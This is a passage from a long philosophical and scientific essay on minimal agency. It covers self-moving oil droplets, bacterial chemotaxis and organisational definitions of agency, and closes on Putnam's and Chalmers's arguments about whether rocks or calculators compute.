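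Egbert considers this a basic form of adaptive self-preservation. The refuelling droplets that moved made more surfactant than the ones he held still, but the stationary droplets also kept reacting, more slowly. When a moving droplet could deplete the contents of its dish, the areas it had already emptied eventually cut it off from fresh fuel. The simulations are better evidence that movement speeds up the reaction than that it prolongs it.

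### Kauffman's autonomous agents

The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed a stricter test in his book *Investigations* (2000). He defined an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. A work cycle is a series of steps that converts free energy into work and returns the working parts to their starting state. A petrol engine goes through work cycles but can't reproduce itself, so it doesn't meet the definition. Kauffman sketched an imaginary molecular agent that would do both. A short strand of DNA would copy itself by joining two shorter pieces, using energy from a phosphate compound, and light would then restore the compound so that the process could begin again.

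Kauffman also argued that work is energy released through a constraint. Gunpowder that burns in the open pushes air in every direction and moves nothing in particular. Inside a cannon, the barrel confines the hot gas, which can then expand only by pushing the ball out. Building a constraint usually takes work too, as casting the barrel did. A cannon relies on an outside foundry for that work, whereas a cell uses the work it does to build the constraints that let it do more work.

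By this definition bacteria are autonomous agents, because they divide and the enzyme that makes their ATP returns to its starting state after each turn. A candle flame can light another candle, which is a kind of reproduction, but it has no working parts that go through a cycle. The droplets of Hanczyc and colleagues do a little work as they push through the water, but they run down without repeating a cycle and do not make new droplets.

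Kauffman's definition requires an agent to reproduce, but reproduction seems to matter more to evolution than to acting. A mule is sterile, yet it pulls carts and kicks people. Kauffman's defenders could answer that the mule's cells divide, but then the cells meet the definition and the mule still doesn't.

### Closure of constraints

In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015), Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio gave a definition that doesn't require reproduction. A structure is a constraint on a process over a given period if the process would go differently without it and leaves the structure's relevant features unchanged during that period. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out of it intact, so it is a constraint on that reaction. Enzymes eventually break down, and something has to replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second constrains the process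 that makes or repairs the first. A set of constraints has closure if each member depends on at least one other and at least one other depends on it. The system still takes in matter and energy from outside.

In the citrate-using bacteria, transporters let in citrate, which supplies energy and carbon. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, use both to make new transporters and the enzymes that produce the membrane. The membrane holds the transporters in place and stops the ribosomes' raw materials from drifting away. Each of these constraints depends on others in the cell and helps maintain others.

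A candle's wick is also a constraint, because it guides the wax and lasts much longer than any drop of wax that passes through it. But the flame does not make the wick, and slowly burns it. The flame's shape, a hot zone with gas streaming upwards, also channels air and vapour, and the burning renews that shape. If the shape is a single constraint, the flame sustains itself without closure, which needs at least two constraints that support each other. A critic could count the hot zone and the rising stream as two constraints, since each helps maintain the other. The definition gives limited guidance on how to divide up such a system, but under either division the wick and the wax come from outside.

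The droplets fall somewhere between flames and cells. Their reaction keeps the surface tension uneven, which drives a flow that clears away surfactant and carries the droplet into fresh solution, where the reaction can continue. But the droplet doesn't make more nitrobenzene or oleic anhydride, so its chemistry uses up what the experimenters put in.

### What information is worth to a system

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use information instead of structure, and their method applies to any physical system. They measure how much a system's chance of continuing to exist depends on the match between its state and its environment's.

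They begin by dividing the world into a system *X* and an environment *Y*, and choosing a period of time *τ*. They describe both with probabilities, as if there were many copies of the system in many environments. The viability of the system is the negative of its entropy at the end of the period:

*V* = −*S*(*X*<sub>τ</sub>) = Σ *p*(*x*<sub>τ</sub>) log₂ *p*(*x*<sub>τ</sub>)

Entropy here measures, in bits, how widely probability is spread over a system's possible states. A system certain to be in one state has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally likely to be in any of eight states has an entropy of 3 bits. Living things must keep their entropy low because hardly any arrangements of their atoms are alive. If the probability is spread widely over the possible arrangements, the system is almost certainly not in a living one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that for every way to arrange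 the atoms of an *E. coli* cell into a living cell, there are about 2<sup>46,000,000</sup> ways to arrange them into something else.

The next step is a counterfactual. They keep the same mix of systems and the same mix of environments, but pair them at random, which destroys any correlation between the two at the start. Then they let events run exactly as before. The value of the information is the viability lost through this scrambling:

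Δ*V* = *S*(*X*<sub>τ</sub>, scrambled) − *S*(*X*<sub>τ</sub>, actual)

The worked example is a simulated creature that lives on a line of five positions. It starts in the middle, and food is equally likely to be at any of the five. The creature has a record of where the food is, moves towards that position, and eats when it comes within one step of the food. If it goes too long without eating, it dies, which adds 100 bits of entropy because many more of its possible states are dead ones than living ones.

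At the start the record is always right, so the creature has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food. Scrambling makes the record independent of where the food is. This does no harm if the food is at one of the three middle positions, where the creature can eat straight away. But if the food is at one end and the record sends the creature elsewhere, it starves. This happens in nearly a quarter of cases. The value of the information is about 22.1 bits.

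Only some of the 2.32 bits matter, because the creature gains nothing from knowing which of the three middle positions holds the food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information as the least information that leaves viability unchanged. Here the creature need only distinguish the left end, the middle three positions and the right end, which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. That takes about 1.37 bits, roughly 60 per cent of the total.

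Information can also do harm. In a second version of the model, the creature moves away from where its record places the food, and the information's value becomes about −13.7 bits. The amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits, because the record still affects whether the creature survives. This helps the measure handle self-destructive behaviour, such as a person using a map to walk into danger.

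### Applying the measure to rocks and flames

Kolchinsky and Wolpert first consider rocks lying in fields over a year. Swapping the rocks between fields would not make them more likely to crumble, so the value of their information is very low. The value is similarly low for hurricanes over an hour, as long as each one is moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air. But a bird that has hidden food could not find its stores if it were moved to a random part of the forest, and would be more likely to die within the year.

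By the same reasoning, a candle flame has a value near zero. If people moved lit candles at random between still rooms, the flames would burn just as well for the next few minutes. The flame has a large flow of energy and the rock has almost none, yet their values on this measure are about the same.

That result depends on the choice of rooms. Suppose half the rooms are draughty and all the lit candles are in still rooms, because draughts have already blown out the others. Moving the lit candles at random would now put some of them out. The method would therefore assign the flames information about draughts, even though they had only survived where conditions suited them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the researcher chooses the timescale, the starting probabilities and the boundary of the system. They suggest choosing whatever makes the measured information largest, but this would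 make the problem worse for candles.

Another version of their measure concerns information a system picks up as it goes along. It leaves the starting pairs unchanged and scrambles the environment's continuing influence on the system. Bacteria that sense food and swim towards it depend on such information. A droplet in a maze also responds continually to its surroundings, but it would still be oil if it went the wrong way, so the information would be worth little to it. Egbert's refuelling system might score higher, since its reaction speeds up or slows down depending on where the droplet goes.

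Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. They acknowledge weaknesses in using negative entropy to measure existence. A person and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep a high viability while turning into something else. The researcher also chooses the viability function, but they argue that survival is a far less arbitrary standard than an ad hoc goal, because almost any other goal requires it.

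### Is the difference only one of degree?

Chemists have made droplets with features that the ones in the mazes lacked. *Evolution of Proliferative Model Protocells Highly Responsive to the Environment* describes droplets containing a surfactant that catalyses its own formation, which makes the droplets divide repeatedly. In *Acceleration of lipid reproduction by emergence of microscopic motion*, a lipid that speeds up its own production also sets octanol droplets moving, and the movement speeds up production further. *Origin of Species before Origin of Life* reports an experiment in which a robot mixed droplets from four ingredients and scored them on how well they moved, divided or vibrated. The scores rose over 21 rounds of selection. If chemists can add such features one at a time, there may be no point at which a droplet stops being mere chemistry and becomes an agent.

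Some of these features are less lifelike than they sound. The robot made every new generation and selected which recipes to keep, so the droplets did not reproduce or compete for food. *Designing with Protocells* says that droplets of strong alkali in olive oil have a metabolism, but their reaction turns the oil into soap and does not rebuild the droplet. The self-catalysing surfactants support the objection better, because they help to make more of themselves. But the experimenters supply the precursors, and one self-producing molecule is far from a set of parts that produce one another.

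The objection is probably right that there is no sharp boundary, but there can still be a difference, just as a four-year-old is not an adult even though there is no exact moment at which a child becomes one. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that agency need not appear all at once, and they distinguish several conditions that a system may meet without meeting the rest. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints, and goal-directed if its activity is biased towards keeping it viable. To be an agent, it must also adjust its dealings with its environment in anticipation of what may happen. By that standard, even a cell with closure of constraints would not be an agent unless it also regulated its exchanges with its environment in this way.

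If chemists build a droplet that makes its own constraints and adjusts its behaviour to preserve them, it will count as an agent under the organisational account, which does not depend on any particular chemistry. Candle flames still would not count, because a flame does not make its own wick or wax and burns them at the same rate whether they are plentiful or nearly gone.

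## A bacterium swimming towards food

Many strains of *Escherichia coli*, the species in Lenski's flasks, can swim by turning thin surface filaments called flagella. Over time they tend to end up where certain sugars and amino acids are more concentrated. Biologists call this chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, and it is the usual example for writers who think that agency begins with simple life. A swimming bacterium takes in its own energy, responds to information about its surroundings and changes those surroundings, so it seems to have energy, computation and thin action. It also makes its own parts, which the oil droplets could not do.

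### Runs, tumbles and a short memory

An *E. coli* cell has two ways of moving. When its flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, ending up pointing in a roughly random direction. A run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of that. The cell can't turn towards food, but it tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so runs in good directions last longer than runs in bad ones. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* describes the result as a biased random walk.

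*Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that a swimming bacterium detects a gradient by comparing concentrations at different times. The cell is too small to detect it by comparing the concentrations at its two ends as it swims.

The process starts with receptors that span the cell's membrane. *E. coli* has five kinds, four of which detect particular nutrients, signalling molecules or toxins. Inside the cell, the receptors are attached to an enzyme called CheA, which transfers phosphate groups from ATP to a small protein, CheY. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space* describes the rest of the pathway. CheY with a phosphate attached diffuses to the flagellar motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate and ends the signal.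 When an attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the run continues.

The receptors adapt, which keeps a cell in a rich solution from running indefinitely in whatever direction it was facing. An enzyme called CheR adds small chemical groups, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes CheA more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them, and it works faster when CheA has given it phosphate. A rise in attractant makes CheA less active, and therefore CheB too, so methyl groups build up until CheA returns to its usual activity.

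This adjustment happens more slowly than attractant binds. For a few seconds the methyl groups still reflect the earlier concentration, while the bound attractant reflects the present one, and CheA's activity depends on the difference. A cell that has come from a weaker solution therefore extends its run, while a cell in the same place that has come from a stronger solution soon tumbles. According to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the system can respond when the share of receptors with attractant bound changes by only about one part in a thousand.

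This is a good candidate for a computation. The methyl groups stand for the recent concentration, at least in the sense that they vary with it, and the cell tumbles more or less often according to a rule that compares past and present concentrations. The cell also changes its surroundings. In the 1960s Julius Adler, a biochemist in Madison, Wisconsin, put *E. coli* in the centre of a dish of soft agar that contained nutrients. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Adler (2025), the cells ate the nutrients around them, which created the gradients they then followed.

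### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde describe an agent as something that acts by itself according to a goal or norm. They draw three conditions from this description and hold that each is necessary for agency and that the three together are sufficient.

The condition of individuality requires a system to separate itself from its surroundings without depending on an observer. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every individual depended on an observer in this way, each observer would need another observer, without end. A bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane and the enzymes inside it, so it would be a distinct thing whether or not anyone observed it.

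Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be an active source of its interaction with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the agent need not be the side that powers the interaction. The wind supplies most of the energy that carries a gliding bird, which makes only small adjustments to its wings, but the bird is still flying somewhere. Measuring which side has more causal influence is not enough either. Somebody who dives off a cliff and somebody who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, and the physical difference between them lasts only a split second.

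Their solution is that an agent modulates the interaction, which means that it changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* the state of the environment and *Q* the set of conditions on their interaction. The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The last line adds an asymmetry, because during some period *T* the agent's state changes *p*, a subset of the conditions. A diver's leg muscles change the condition from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls the diver down. A bacterium's chemistry changes the direction its motors turn, which changes what the cell will meet next. On this account, an agent does not have to supply most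 of the energy for what it does.

Finally, the normativity condition requires the modulation to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of the tremor in their hand, but the tremor is not aimed at anything, so it is not an action. Unlike a planet moving under gravity, a bacterium searching for food can fail.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

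| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction meet its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell gaining or losing water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

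The answers in the last column are about particular interactions. A person can be an agent when they reach for a cup but not when their hand shakes as they hold it. Similarly, a bacterium may be an agent when it swims but not when water seeps through its membrane. The seeping water affects the surroundings, and the cell has energy and proteins that process signals, but the cell is not doing anything in that exchange. A system can therefore have all three ingredients without every effect it has being one of its actions.

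### How a cell could have a norm of its own

A thermostat's target temperature comes from whoever set the dial, but Barandiaran and colleagues trace the bacterium's norm to its precariousness, meaning that it falls apart unless its own activity keeps it going. Each process in the cell depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible, and any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. Some surroundings are therefore good for the cell's survival and others are bad, whatever an observer prefers. They conclude that a cell ought to do something to continue to exist, whatever it is actually doing. They take the idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that the goal of metabolism is simply to be, because an organism has to keep doing something to exist at all.

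Critics can question whether a bacterium ought to feed just because it will die otherwise. A candle flame will go out unless wax keeps rising up the wick, but few people would say that the flame ought to draw up wax. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that a bacterium regulates its activity in ways that may succeed or fail. They can add that "ought" here has no moral force and only distinguishes activity that keeps the cell going from activity that does not. Bacteria clearly have norms in this weak sense, but describing them this way adds little to the causal facts.

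Survival is also an awkward standard for organisms that die in order to breed. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) describe *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials. The males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they damage their livers and guts, and they die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters keep away from females live longer. The mating is a failure by the standard of survival, but a success by the standard of natural selection if it leaves more offspring.

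Barandiaran and colleagues also allow for norms that don't concern metabolism directly. They think patterns of brain activity, habits and social practices can be precarious, self-sustaining networks too, and that such networks can have these norms. They therefore hold that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary, although many summaries say their account excludes anything without a metabolism. This makes their definition more flexible, but it doesn't obviously help with *Antechinus*, since the frantic mating sustains the species and not any pattern in the male.

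### Movement as part of metabolism

*Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Moreno and Etxeberria, 2005) argues that the simplest organisms move and build themselves through a single organisation. The same kinds of chemical change do both jobs, and the distinction between them is only conceptual. In *E. coli*, for example, CheA takes its phosphate from ATP, which the cell also uses to make proteins. Protons flowing back into the cell power both the flagellar motors and the enzyme that makes ATP.

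Moreno and Etxeberria think the two aspects began to separate as some groups of organisms that depended on movement became larger. These organisms developed a specialised system for sensing and moving, which in animals is the nervous system. Its activity no longer follows metabolism, the chemistry of feeding and repair. A dog can watch a cat without any matching change in its digestion. But the dog's nerve cells still depend on metabolism for energy and new parts.

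Moreno points out in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018) that "the simplest agent" can mean the simplest one known to exist or the simplest one that could exist. *E. coli* may be close to the simplest known agent, but it has more than four thousand genes and billions of years of evolution behind it, so it may still be far more complicated than an agent has to be. A chemist might one day build something simpler. Moreno argues that anyone who attempts this should still study how living things became agents, partly because some minimal cases are paradoxical.

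### Why viruses are usually excluded

Viruses are much simpler than bacteria, and they reproduce and evolve. But a virus particle outside a cell has no metabolism. It takes in no energy and replaces none of its parts, so it is stable in the way a rock is, and it has no activity to regulate. Inside a cell, the host's ribosomes make the virus's proteins and the host's metabolism supplies the energy.

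The virus therefore does badly on individuality, because the processes that produce it belong mostly to the host. It also does badly on asymmetry, because a virus particle can't swim and drifts until it happens to touch a suitable cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson also treat replicators that depend on a host as a side case. They argue that the evidence for closure of constraints, in which a system's working structures maintain one another, is weaker when a host supplies some of those structures.

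Bacteria need outside help too, because they cannot live without food. But food is only raw material. Even a parasitic bacterium living inside another cell makes its proteins on its own ribosomes, whereas a virus relies on its host for the machinery as well as the material.

### Attractants that are not food

In 1969 Adler published results that complicate the bacterium's case for agency. He wanted to know whether *E. coli* swims towards chemicals because of what they do for its metabolism or only because its receptors detect them. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list what he found:

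- Some chemicals that the cells metabolised extensively did not attract them.
- Some chemicals that they could not metabolise did attract them.
- Attractants still worked when the cells had another chemical they could metabolise.
- Chemicals with similar structures competed with one another as attractants, as if for the same receptor.
- Some mutants no longer swam towards certain attractants but could still metabolise them.

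Adler concluded that metabolising an attractant was neither necessary nor sufficient for chemotaxis. His bacteria swam towards chemicals that gave them no energy, whereas the citrate in Lenski's flasks had been a source of energy that the cells could not take up.

Even so, a bacterium may have a norm of its own. A runner who wants sugar and picks up a drink sweetened with saccharin has made a mistake, but has still acted. The bacterium's swimming can go wrong in a similar way. If most of the chemicals its receptors detect are useful in its usual surroundings, swimming towards them will usually help it survive. The definition given by Barandiaran and colleagues requires little more than that the system change its interaction with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of the processes that constitute it.

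Adler's results cast doubt on whether the norm guides the swimming. If he was right, a starving cell and a well-fed one with the same receptors would respond to an attractant in the same way. *Defining Agency* describes a bacterium that passes all three tests, but its chemotaxis depends on its metabolism, which did not seem to be true of Adler's. Barandiaran and colleagues also say in a footnote that a subsystem acts as an external constraint on an agent if it regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the agent's current state. Adler's bacterium would have such a subsystem. Its swimming would still help it survive, but only because natural selection had favoured cells with useful receptors, not because anything in the cell adjusted the swimming to the cell's needs.

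Later experiments found a closer link between what *E. coli* metabolises and what it swims towards. Adler had found that *E. coli* metabolised glycerol but did not swim towards it, yet Igor Zhulin and his collaborators saw cells swim towards glycerol at similar concentrations. Researchers have also found that metabolism affects how *E. coli* responds to the amino acid proline, to succinate and to oxygen. *The chemosensory systems of Vibrio cholerae* notes that one of *E. coli*'s five receptors responds to redox state. This is roughly how readily electrons are moving from one molecule to another, and it depends on the cell's metabolism.

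Another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, seems to steer mainly by its metabolism. It isn't attracted to chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't metabolise. When experimenters block its ability to use one food, it stops swimming towards that food but still swims towards others. It also stops responding to the attractants they tested when it already has something else to metabolise.

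### Swimming by metabolism alone

Egbert and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether a cell without receptors could find food. They reduced metabolism to one reaction, in which a catalyst used a material and a source of energy to make more of itself. The catalyst also broke down steadily, so a cell that ran out of either resource would lose its catalyst. Metabolism affected movement only by making a cell more likely to tumble as its amount of catalyst grew. Starving cells therefore ran, while well-fed ones tumbled so often that they stayed almost in place.

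The simulations began with 100 cells spread evenly over a square. The cells gathered around a patch of food, but not when a different food was available everywhere. With two patches of different foods, they gathered at both. When Egbert and colleagues added a chemical that prevented the cells from using one of the foods, they left that patch and kept gathering at the other. They also moved away from a substance that poisoned their metabolism. Experimenters had seen all four patterns in real bacteria.

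In one of two further simulations, cells could use a food on the right of the square only after picking up another substance on the left, and the food attracted only the cells that had done so. In the other, the material was most concentrated on one side of the square and the energy source on an adjacent side, and there was a patch of toxin. The cells collected where the combined effect of all three chemicals let their metabolism run well enough, rather than where either resource was most plentiful.

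These simulated cells respond to the state of the processes that keep them going, which is what sets their norm on the organisational account. They show that a cell needs very little machinery to guide itself this way, but not that any real bacterium does so, which Egbert and colleagues did not claim. Responding to metabolism is also not always the better method. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple cells that responded only to their surroundings with cells that responded only to their metabolism, and found situations in which each kind failed to behave in ways that would prolong its survival. A simple switch between the two methods was enough to combine them.

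*E. coli* itself seems to use both. Its swimming usually helps it survive, but its metabolic state guides only some of that swimming. Anyone who thinks an agent's behaviour must be guided by a norm, and not merely conform to it, should therefore regard the bacterium as an agent in only some of its responses to chemicals.

### Regulation that looks ahead

Barandiaran and colleagues already require more than self-maintenance, as the case of passive osmosis shows. López-Díaz and Gershenson also require anticipation. In their view, ordinary feedback on a fixed set of variables is not enough if something outside the system has determined what those variables are. They propose an "anticipatory modulation index" to make anticipation measurable:

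AMI = *L*(*A* | *S*, *E*, *H*, *V*) − *L*(*A* | *S*, *E*, *H*, *V*, *I*)

*L* is the error in predicting what the system does, *A*. The prediction on the left uses what the system senses (*S*), its environment (*E*), its history (*H*) and its viability (*V*), which is roughly how far it is from dying. The prediction on the right also uses *I*, internal states that may represent future possibilities. The index is positive if knowing *I* reduces the error. Because a correlation can mislead, López-Díaz and Gershenson add a stronger test, which is to disrupt *I* and see whether this impairs useful action in unfamiliar conditions, beyond the effect of any general damage to the system.

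How *E. coli* would score is unclear. A cell that extends its run because the attractant has been increasing benefits only if the increase continues, so its behaviour amounts to a simple forecast. But the methyl groups behind the forecast depend on recent concentrations, which *H* already covers, so adding them to the prediction might reduce the error very little. López-Díaz and Gershenson would also count the bacterium's production of its own receptors and motors in its favour. They present the index as a first approximation, to be used alongside other measures, so even a low score would not settle whether the bacterium is an agent.

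They also raise their objection about flames and hurricanes against *Defining Agency*, but it is less effective there because that definition already requires regulation. The definition does not mention anticipation, though, so a cell that only reacted to shortages after they began could meet it. The real disagreement between them is whether such a cell would be acting.

### Can something act without beliefs?

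The philosopher Tyler Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, grants a primitive form of agency to organisms that have no perceptions, beliefs or other representations. He counts a movement as agency when it serves the organism's needs and belongs to the whole organism, not merely to one of its parts. This account suits *E. coli*, which shows no sign of representing where its food is. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, a swimming cell receives only a sequence of rises and falls in a concentration. It would extend its run in the same way if an experimenter raised the concentration everywhere at once.

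Burge's criterion is harder to apply to a bacterium than to a dog. One could say that the whole cell swims, since all of it moves and benefits, or that a handful of proteins controls the motors and the rest of the cell is carried along. Evidence that metabolism affects the swimming supports the first description, because metabolism involves most of the cell.

Water molecules constantly knock a swimming bacterium off course. If this turns it towards a weaker solution, the concentration it meets falls and it tumbles sooner. The collisions don't explain this correction, so the bacterium meets a requirement of Frankfurt's account of guidance that the oil droplet failed. A similar uncertainty remains about whether the bacterium is guiding its movements or only a mechanism inside it is.

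Davidson's theory still excludes bacteria, however well they swim, because they have no beliefs or desires. The philosopher Fermín Fulda argues that anyone who makes agency depend on cognition has to treat bacteria either as mere automata or as thinkers. He thinks they are too adaptable to be automata, but they lack a thinker's open-ended sensitivity to reasons. He proposes instead that an agent is something that can respond to affordances, the opportunities and dangers in its surroundings. A defender of Davidson can agree with Fulda about how bacteria behave and still reserve the word "action" for things done for reasons.

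In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda also offers a way to recognise goals, using the example of a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if the gazelle had kept going straight, the cheetah would have too. The cheetah does whatever catching the gazelle requires, so catching it is the goal. A group of *E. coli* cells passes a similar test, because they will gather on whichever side of a dish has the attractant. But we can't tell from this test whether their goal is food or attractants, and Adler's experiments showed that the two are not always the same.

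### Does calling a bacterium an agent explain anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne generalise this worry. Organisms reliably head towards death and stay close to the ground, yet biologists do not call these goals. If behaviour alone cannot identify a goal, researchers need other evidence, and DiFrisco and Gawne think only two kinds are available. The first is a mental representation of the goal, which some animals have, though perhaps very few. The second is a history of natural selection. In organisms without such representations, behaviour looks goal-directed because selection favoured ancestors that behaved that way, and biologists already call this adaptation. If they are right, yeast, ferns and mammals have nothing in common that "agency" is needed to explain.

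They also reject the suggestion that bacteria have a little agency and people have a lot. Flight evolved gradually, but it doesn't help to say that the wingless dinosaurs from which birds descend could fly a little. In their view, biological agency is an empty concept that leads to no testable predictions.

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses them of a category error. He argues that they treat agency as a rival to explanations by mechanism and natural selection, when it is one of the things those explanations are about. Photosynthesis, too, is just a set of molecular processes, but biologists still find the word useful. Animals' eyes evolved by natural selection, but explaining vision still requires optics and neuroscience. Similarly, we can't predict which way a hare will turn, or whether a tired fox will give up, just from knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares. Ball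 hopes that a theory of agency would show how organisms combine such circumstances to reach a decision. He accepts that some writers have claimed too much for agency, including that mechanisms cannot explain it.

Ball is right that a capacity can be real even though it has mechanisms and evolved by natural selection. That part of his criticism doesn't apply to *Defining Agency*, which describes the kind of organisation that would produce agency. His comparison with photosynthesis is less convincing, because biologists broadly agree on which processes count as photosynthesis but not on what counts as agency. Ball says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues its prey much as a fox does, but through simpler feedback between sensing and movement. However, phages can't swim, and most writers on minimal agency exclude viruses.

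Chemotaxis research partly answers the objection that the concept of agency is unproductive. *Defining Agency* has three authors, two of whom helped build simulated cells whose metabolism alone controls how they swim, and their account of agency gives them a reason to care whether real cells do the same. Yet microbiologists had already found signs of this in *A. brasilense* and *E. coli*, and they could measure how a cell's metabolism affects its swimming without deciding whether the cell is an agent.

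## Rocks, calculators and simulations

The proteins that guide a swimming *E. coli* cell seem to compute, but the cell also feeds and repairs itself, so it is a poor test of whether computation alone is enough for agency. A pocket calculator is a better test because it does little besides compute. Some philosophers have argued that even rocks compute, which would make rocks agents if computation is enough for agency.

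### How a rock could run a program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object exposed to its surroundings implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. David Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets out Putnam's argument step by step, then tries to answer it.

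Take an automaton that has two states, A and B, and switches between them at every step. If it starts in A, its first four states are A, B, A, B. Now suppose that a rock on a sunny windowsill warms steadily from 20.0 °C at noon to 20.4 °C at 12:04. It takes three steps to map the rock onto the automaton:

1. Divide the four minutes into one-minute intervals. The rock is between 20.0 and 20.1 °C in the first minute, between 20.1 and 20.2 °C in the next, and so on. Call these four conditions *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄.
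2. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in *s*₁ or *s*₃, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*₂ or *s*₄.
3. Let *a* stand for A, and *b* for B.

The rock now goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B. Grouping the temperatures differently produces a different automaton. A two-state automaton without inputs can follow only four rules, and the same rock matches all four during the same four minutes:

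| Rule | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch | A | B | A | B |
| Go to B and stay there | A | B | B | B |
| Go to A and stay there | B | A | A | A |
| Never change | A | A | A | A |

The mapping requires little of the rock except that it not return to an earlier condition during the four minutes. If it did, one temperature might have to stand for both A and B. Putnam thought that ordinary objects never return to exactly the same total state, because they are always exposed to radiation from natural clocks. The same method works for a longer program, with more intervals.

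In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He argued that the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as WordStar, a word-processing program. On the usual definition of computation, he argued, the wall was therefore running WordStar, and a big enough wall would be running every program.

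### What the rock would have done under a cloud

Chalmers objects that the mapping matches only what the rock happened to do. He does not rely on the objection that "between 20.0 and 20.1 °C or between 20.2 and 20.3 °C" is not a real state of the rock, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would settle the matter.

Chalmers argues that to implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from state *a* to state *b* whenever it was in *a*, however it got there. The rock on the windowsill doesn't meet this condition. If a cloud had covered the sun halfway through the second minute, the rock might have stayed at 20.15 °C for a while, and so remained in *b* after the automaton had switched back to A. The mapping also leaves out any states that the automaton doesn't visit on this run. If the automaton had two more states, C and D, and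 a rule for switching between them, nothing about the rock would correspond to that rule.

A calculator passes this test. It shows 408 when someone enters 17 × 24, but would have shown 425 if they had entered 17 × 25, because pressing 5 instead of 4 would have changed what its circuit did.

Chalmers admits that adding a clock and a dial would let the rock pass too, at least for automata without inputs. The clock goes through its states regardless of its surroundings, and the dial stays where someone sets it. Each dial position gives a new series of combinations with the clock's states, and the mapping can use the spare combinations for automaton states that the actual run never reaches. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only follow a fixed path into a loop.

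Adding inputs makes an automaton harder to implement, because the system must respond correctly to every input in every state. But this condition is still too easy to meet. A device that answers 0 to every number gives the same outputs as an automaton that tests whether each number is prime and then answers 0 in either case. If the device also had a dial and kept a list of its inputs, it would implement that automaton without testing whether any number is prime.

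Chalmers therefore requires the physical system to have parts that match the parts of the computation. In his "combinatorial-state automata", each state is a list of smaller states, like the contents of a computer's memory cells. Each item on the list must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. The device that keeps a list of past inputs has no region that holds the result of dividing by 7, so it no longer counts as a prime tester. For a complex program, very few systems have the right structure.

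Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that over a limited period every open system still goes through the same sequence of states as one run of a program. If that sequence is all that actually happens, it may seem odd that events that never happened make the difference between a mind and a rock. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks computation produces conscious experience, but it is less serious for agency, because agency is a capacity, and having a capacity depends partly on what one would do in other circumstances. For example, Frankfurt's driver is in control of his coasting car because he would steer if it began to drift, even if it never does.

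### Systems whose function is to compute

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has developed another way to exclude rocks, called the mechanistic account. In *Morphological Computation*, Miłkowski (2018) describes computation on this account as a causal process in a mechanism whose function is to process certain physical differences according to a rule. A calculator processes differences in voltage, but a machine could also use holes in a punched card if it responded to them in the right way. The definition does not require the voltages or holes to mean anything.

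The rock fails the causal requirement because the mapping groups its temperatures without regard to what causes what. A planet is a harder case, since its position at one moment helps determine its position at the next, as in a computer program that predicts orbits. But the planet doesn't compute its orbit, because computing is not its function.

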